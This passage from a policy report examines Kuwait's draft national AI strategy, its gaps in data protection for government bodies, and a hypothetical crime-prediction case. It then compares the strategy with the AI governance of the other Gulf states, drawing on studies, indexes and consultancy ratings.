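A company may also need to check which data classification policy applies to it. GCC LexAI's *Kuwait AI & Digital Transformation* lists one from CITRA, while CAIT has told government bodies to follow the National Cybersecurity Center's. Because GCC LexAI's summaries are AI-generated, its entry doesn't prove that both policies are in force, but it is a reason to check with the two agencies. The site also describes central bank rules that require banks to keep human oversight of their technology systems.

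Kuwait had no AI-specific rules when Al-Khalifa wrote in December 2024, and it still appears to have no general AI law. The nearest thing to one in 2026 was Decree-Law No. 102 on the media, which replaces three older laws (Arab Times, *Kuwait introduces new Media Regulation Law, repeals three existing media laws*, 2026). It covers AI, along with advertising, reviews and competitions (Arab Times, *Kuwait's New Media Law Tightens Rules for Influencers*, 2026). The law may affect an influencer who promotes a product with an AI-generated video, but it is unlikely to cover AI used in a hospital or police station.

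### The government's own data

The main criticism of these rules is that they do not cover the government's own data practices. Albous and colleagues point out that the Data Privacy Protection Regulation applies only to telecoms and IT service providers, and they call for comprehensive legislation to protect privacy in every sector, including government.

The omission is especially awkward for an AI strategy that concentrates on public services. Ministries hold medical, school and police records, and under the draft they would share more of them. The regulation would require phone companies, but not ministries, to give people access to their data, even though the ministries' files are far more sensitive.

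Government bodies must classify their data, and the National Cybersecurity Center can stop them from sending sensitive records abroad. The rules on outside cloud providers also protect ministries that use them. These measures help keep records confidential and secure, but they don't give citizens a say in how ministries use those records.

No official reply to Albous and colleagues has turned up. The closest statement of the government's position comes from October 2025, when Arab Times reported that CITRA had outlined a vision for secure and ethical use of AI across the government. That general aim does not address whether the privacy regulation should apply to ministries. A law could exempt police and tax authorities from some privacy rights, which officials might reasonably argue is necessary, and still cover the rest of the government.

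### A hypothetical case: crime prediction on a foreign cloud

The draft lists crime prediction among its uses of AI. Suppose the Interior Ministry buys a tool that estimates how likely individuals are to commit a crime, and a foreign company runs it in a data centre outside Kuwait. The tool confuses a shopkeeper with another man of the same name, and the police begin to stop and question him.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it would require |
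|---|---|---|
| National Cybersecurity Center's rules | The ministry | Classify the police records and get approval before processing sensitive ones abroad |
| Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework | The company | Get CITRA's authorisation, protect the records and return or destroy them when the contract ends |
| Data Privacy Protection Regulation | The company, as an IT service provider | Have a lawful basis for processing the data and respect users' rights |
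| Draft strategy | Nobody yet | Nothing that CITRA or a court could enforce |

The National Cybersecurity Center might refuse permission or insist that the company receive only coded records. Coding the records would limit the damage from a leak, but it would not help the shopkeeper if the ministry had already merged his file with the other man's. None of the rules in the table requires the ministry to test the tool's accuracy or a police officer to check a score before acting on it.

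The draft could lead to some improvements. The steering committee might question the project, and the ministry might follow the principle of transparency and announce that it uses the tool. Under shared responsibility, the company could become responsible for testing it. The tool probably would not need a safety brake, at least under Microsoft's criteria, because it does not control physical infrastructure. If the tool gave higher scores to people of a particular nationality or neighbourhood, the most relevant principle would be fairness, which the draft omits.

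The shopkeeper would first have to find out that a score existed. If he did, he could ask the company to show him his data and correct it. The company might reply that he is not one of its users, since its customer is the ministry, or that only the ministry can change a police record. He could then complain to CITRA, which could investigate the company but, on Albous and colleagues' reading, could not use the privacy regulation against the ministry. He would be left to complain to the ministry or bring a case under Kuwait's general law, where he might struggle to prove that the police stopped him because of the score.

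He would be better protected if the company leaked his file. The company might then have to report the breach within 24 hours, and it could face a fine, an order to compensate him or the loss of its authorisation.

Moving the tool to a data centre in Kuwait, such as Microsoft's planned cloud region, would not solve his problem. The ministry would no longer need permission to process the records abroad, so the project would lose one of its few outside checks. The ministry could do more for him without a new AI law. It could use its contract with the company to require accuracy tests, a log of every score and a way to correct mistakes. It could also order its officers not to stop anyone because of a score alone.

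## Comparison with the other Gulf states' AI strategies

Kuwait is the only one of the six Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) states whose main AI plan still appears to be a draft. The other five have gone further in different ways, though none has a general AI law in force, according to Modulos' *AI Governance in the Gulf* (2026). Modulos sells compliance software, so it benefits if Gulf rules look demanding, but its guide *AI regulations in the Middle East* has the most recent details on Oman and Bahrain. The table combines that guide with the older figures in Albous and colleagues.

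| State | Main strategy | Status in late 2026 | Lead body | Public money | Ethics instrument | Binding AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | National Strategy for AI 2031 (2018) | In effect | Federal Authority for AI and Data (announced 2026) | No total found | Charter for AI (2024) | Regulation 10, in Dubai's financial free zone only (2023) |
| Saudi Arabia | National Strategy for Data and AI (2020) | In effect | Saudi Data and AI Authority | $20 billion by 2030 | AI Ethics Principles (updated 2025) | No general AI rules |
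| Qatar | National AI Strategy (2019) | In effect | AI Committee and communications ministry | $2.5 billion in incentives | Principles for ethical AI (2025) | Central bank guidelines for the firms it licenses (2024) |
| Oman | National programme for AI (2024–2026) | Approved 2024 | Ministry of Transport, Communications and IT | No total found | National AI Policy (2025) | The same policy, for bodies within its scope |
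| Bahrain | No comprehensive strategy; General Policy for the Use of AI (2025) | Policy in effect | Information and eGovernment Authority | No total found | The same policy | The same policy, for government bodies; AI bill not passed by July 2026 |
| Kuwait | National AI Strategy 2025–2028 (2024) | Draft | CAIT | No total found | Principles in the draft | No general AI rules; the 2026 media law covers AI |

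The money column is the least reliable. Albous and colleagues do not separate state spending from private investment in the Saudi figure. Their $91 billion figure for the UAE is the extra growth the government hopes to get from AI, rather than spending. The UAE has clearly spent heavily on AI, including on a specialised university and Jais, an Arabic language model. Kuwait's development plan may also include money for AI that nobody has added up.

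### What the other governments have done

The UAE has merged jobs that Kuwait divides among agencies. In June 2026 it announced a federal authority for AI, data and digital government, headed by the AI minister and reporting directly to the Cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The authority will propose legislation, lead the AI strategy and manage the federal government's data platforms, as Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* reports. Kuwait splits that work among CAIT, CITRA and the National Cybersecurity Center, and the draft would bring them together only in a committee.

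A drawback of the Emirati arrangement is that the new authority is supposed to both increase AI's contribution to the economy and propose the rules for AI, so it may be reluctant to propose strict ones. Kuwait at least separates CAIT, which promotes AI in government, from CITRA, a regulator. But the UAE has a minister who can take problems to the Cabinet and whom the Cabinet can hold responsible if nothing happens. The Cabinet regularly discusses AI. At a meeting in November 2026, the prime minister set out plans for AI across government services, including a platform called FedAI, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

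Saudi Arabia also has a dedicated body, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which enforces the data protection law. Modulos counts 48 decisions confirming violations in the year to early 2026. Violators can be fined up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million). In July 2026 SDAIA launched a single national method for identifying and managing AI risks in both government and private organisations. In August the Saudi Cabinet approved the statute of a UNESCO-sponsored centre for AI research and ethics in Riyadh, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026).

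Qatar is smaller, and its model might be easier for Kuwait to copy. A 2021 Cabinet decision created Qatar's AI Committee, whose duties include carrying out the national strategy and coordinating AI projects across government, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *About the AI Committee*. Kuwait's steering committee, which has not been created, would have similar duties.

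Since September 2024, Qatar's central bank has required the financial firms it licenses to adopt an AI strategy, assess risks and disclose certain information about the systems they use. Firms must submit training and testing results for approval if a system is high-risk, and must get approval before launching a fully autonomous system. Bird & Bird's *GCC* describes Qatar as the only country in the region with legally binding AI guidelines. Dubai's financial free zone also has a binding rule, Regulation 10, on personal data that autonomous systems process, but it doesn't apply to the rest of the UAE.

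Qatar's central bank set conditions on AI for the firms it supervises without a national AI law. Kuwait's central bank or its telecom regulator, CITRA, could probably write similar conditions for those it already supervises before the strategy is adopted. These rules would cover a bank's lending software but not a ministry's use of AI.

Oman and Bahrain have dealt with government bodies more directly. Oman's National AI Policy took effect in April 2025, according to Modulos. It requires organisations within its scope to apply governance standards, assess their systems regularly, keep records and report on compliance when asked. Oman also has an AI programme, which its Council of Ministers approved in 2024. The programme covers only 2024–2026, so the government will soon need a new one.

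Bahrain has come closest to passing an AI law. The Shura Council, the appointed upper house, endorsed a 38-article bill in April 2024, with prison terms of up to three years. Members of the elected lower house resisted it, and the government instead proposed a regulatory sandbox that would let companies test products under supervision. Parliament had not passed the bill by July 2026, according to Modulos. Meanwhile, Bahrain issued a general AI use policy that binds government bodies.

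Kuwait is also the only Gulf state without a general data protection law. Its privacy regulation covers only telecoms and IT providers. Modulos argues that data protection law is what binds AI systems in the Gulf today. If so, the regulation's narrow scope is a bigger problem for Kuwaitis than the lack of a general AI law, because none of the other five states has one either.

A committee of GCC digital-government officials approved an initiative to develop a unified Gulf AI strategy, according to the Kuwait Times article *Kuwait committed to enhancing GCC digital integration*. A unified strategy could eventually save CAIT some work, or it could give the Cabinet another reason to delay Kuwait's own.

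### Six strategies compared

Albous and colleagues offer the most detailed comparison of the strategies themselves. They chose one document per state, published between 2018 and 2024 in English or Arabic, and rejected ten others as not relevant enough. Two of them coded the texts using a fixed list of themes, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is the agreement expected by chance), and then settled their remaining differences by discussion. Because of its January 2025 cut-off, the study does not cover Oman's policy, Bahrain's policy or the UAE's new authority.

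The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable solution and political will come together. A study using his theory found all three in the UAE, and Saudi Arabia came close. It found that Qatar had useful digital services but needed a stronger political push for a legal framework, and that Bahrain had not clearly explained what problem AI was meant to solve, beyond inefficiency.

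The study found that Kuwait had clear aims but lacked the political drive to carry them out. This is less damning than it sounds, because the study assessed political will largely from statements in documents about leadership and resources, and a draft that has not reached the Cabinet would naturally contain little about either. The study also used almost the same words about Oman, which it said needed clear implementation plans and measurable goals.

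Oman put a mandatory policy into effect within three months of the study's cut-off, while Kuwait has not published a final strategy. This suggests that the study's diagnosis remains more accurate for Kuwait than for Oman, although the policy's existence doesn't prove that Omani ministries follow it.

The study also counts which of ten ethical principles each strategy mentions:

| Principle | Strategies that mention it, out of six |
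|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | 6 |
| Accountability | 5 |
| Transparency | 5 |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 4 |
| Human oversight and control | 3 |
| Robustness and safety | 3 |
| Sustainability | 2 |
| Human-centred values | 2 |
| Collaboration and inclusivity | 1 |
| Benefit to humanity | 1 |

The UAE's strategy includes eight principles, Bahrain's and Oman's six each, Saudi Arabia's five, Kuwait's four and Qatar's three. These counts are more useful than the averaged scores in the same table, which don't follow from the stated formula. A principle that appears in three strategies should average about 0.35, but the table gives 0.58.

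The number of AI principles a country lists is a poor measure of how well it protects people. Qatar has the fewest principles but the strictest rules for banks. Kuwait could list more principles than Saudi Arabia by adding fairness and human oversight to its draft, without giving anyone a new right.

### Ambition and preparedness

In a study for the Arab Monetary Fund, Bendob compared what AI strategies emphasise with what countries are ready to do. He measured readiness using the International Monetary Fund (IMF) AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 countries and combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.

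Kuwait scored 0.46, seventh among the eleven Arab countries in the study and last in the GCC. The UAE scored 0.63, Saudi Arabia 0.58, Qatar and Oman 0.53 each and Bahrain 0.52. Jordan, a much poorer country, was slightly ahead of Kuwait at 0.48. When Bendob grouped the countries by their scores in the four areas, the other five Gulf states formed one cluster. Kuwait was paired with Jordan in the other, which also included Algeria, Egypt, Lebanon and Morocco. Bendob calls this the non-GCC cluster, although Kuwait is a GCC member.

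Bendob measured emphasis by listing terms for each of the IMF's four areas and calculating how prominent they were in each strategy. His method gives more weight to a term that one country uses often and others rarely. Kuwait again stood alone on the resulting map of the texts, this time labelled a leader in innovation and regulation because of the draft's attention to privacy, security and business incubation.

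The label describes only the draft's vocabulary, some of which may not be Kuwait's own, since the draft shares so much wording with Microsoft's guides. Bendob also warns that the mapping technique is not a formal way to find clusters.

He then combined the two measures. He rescaled each so that the lowest country in the group got 0 and the highest got 1, and subtracted:

Gap = strategic emphasis − preparedness

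A positive gap means that a government writes more about a subject than its readiness would suggest. Bendob calculates a gap for each of the four areas but discusses the results by group of countries and gives no figure for Kuwait in the text. As a rough guide, Kuwait's overall readiness score of 0.46 becomes about 0.35 after rescaling, so its gap would be positive if its strategy scored above 0.35 for emphasis.

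Bendob sorted the countries by whether their preparedness and emphasis were high or low, and found none that were low on both. Kuwait was below the group's average for preparedness, so it must have been among the countries with high emphasis. Its draft strategy therefore seems to promise more than the country was ready to deliver.

This was common in the region, where less prepared countries tended to put more emphasis on each of the four areas, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.83. Bendob calls this a paradox and warns the better-prepared states against complacency. A simpler explanation is that governments plan for what they lack. The choice of documents may also have exaggerated the pattern for digital infrastructure, because Bendob's list of terms includes "digital" and he analysed general digital strategies for Algeria, Lebanon and Morocco, three of the less prepared countries.

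### Where the ratings disagree

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) was more positive about Kuwait, rating it an AI "Practitioner" in 2025, together with Qatar, Bahrain and Oman. According to Abu Dhabi Week, no Gulf state reached the top tier, "Pioneers", which includes the United States, the United Kingdom and China. BCG advises governments, so it has a commercial reason to describe a country as promising but in need of help.

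| Measure | What it captures | Kuwait's result |
|---|---|---|
| Political drive, in Albous and colleagues | What documents say about leadership and resources | Too weak, like Oman's |
| Ethical principles, in Albous and colleagues | Whether a strategy mentions a principle | Four of ten, one more than Qatar |
| IMF index | Conditions in the country | 0.46, last in the GCC |
| Strategy terms, in Bendob | How prominent certain words are | Apart from all the others |
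| BCG rating | A consultancy's view of readiness, in broad tiers | Level with Qatar, Bahrain and Oman |

The IMF, BCG and Albous and colleagues all put Kuwait behind the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but they disagree about whether it is also behind Bahrain, Oman and Qatar. BCG's tiers are broad enough for one tier to include both Kuwait, which scores 0.46 on the IMF index, and Bahrain, which scores 0.52, so the IMF and BCG ratings could both be reasonable.

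The IMF index is the best guide to a country's capacity, because it doesn't depend on how well a government writes its strategy. But it relies on data that other organisations publish with a delay, so it may miss recent changes. It also measures general readiness, and a country with good networks and skilled workers could still fail to carry out its AI strategy. Kuwait's record of carrying out earlier plans is better evidence of whether it will carry out this one.

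### The argument over soft regulation

Albous and colleagues describe the Gulf's approach as "soft regulation", steering AI through strategies and ethical guidelines that carry no legal penalty. In 2024 they counted four new governance documents in the region but only one new legal provision on AI. All six states had endorsed UNESCO's voluntary recommendation on AI ethics, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets legal requirements that become stricter as the risk rises.

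The main arguments for soft regulation are speed and flexibility. A ministry can publish guidelines in months and revise them when the technology changes. Saudi Arabia updated both its ethics principles and its generative AI guidelines in 2025, while Bahrain's bill was still stalled more than two years after the upper house endorsed it. Early laws can also target the wrong conduct. A small company might avoid a useful medical product if its managers thought a mistake could send them to prison. Governments that want to attract investors have good reason to worry about deterring companies in this way.

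The argument against relying on principles is that nobody has to follow them. Albous and colleagues warn of "ethicswashing", where a government or company advertises high principles without the oversight to enforce them. A person wrongly refused a benefit by an AI system cannot sue on the basis of a principle alone. Careful companies may also suffer, since they pay for testing that careless competitors can skip.

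The study examined the documents' aims and left their long-term effects to later research, so it does not show that soft regulation made any Gulf state adopt AI faster. The UAE has moved quickly, but it also has strong leadership, a lot of money and some binding rules, so its success can't be credited to soft regulation alone.

The argument from speed is especially weak for Kuwait, which has moved slowly. Its neighbours accepted weak enforcement in exchange for early guidelines, and their data protection laws still give people some protection. Kuwait has also had weak enforcement, but without an adopted strategy or a general privacy law. The one advantage of waiting is that CAIT can now see which of its neighbours' rules work and copy them.

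Governments can also enforce voluntary standards by buying only from companies that meet them. According to Modulos, Dubai now requires companies that supply AI to its government to hold its AI Seal, an otherwise optional certificate. A similar rule might suit Kuwait well, because ministries are the main customers for the projects in its draft. It would push suppliers to meet standards before any AI law passed, although a ministry that misused a certified system would still face no penalty.
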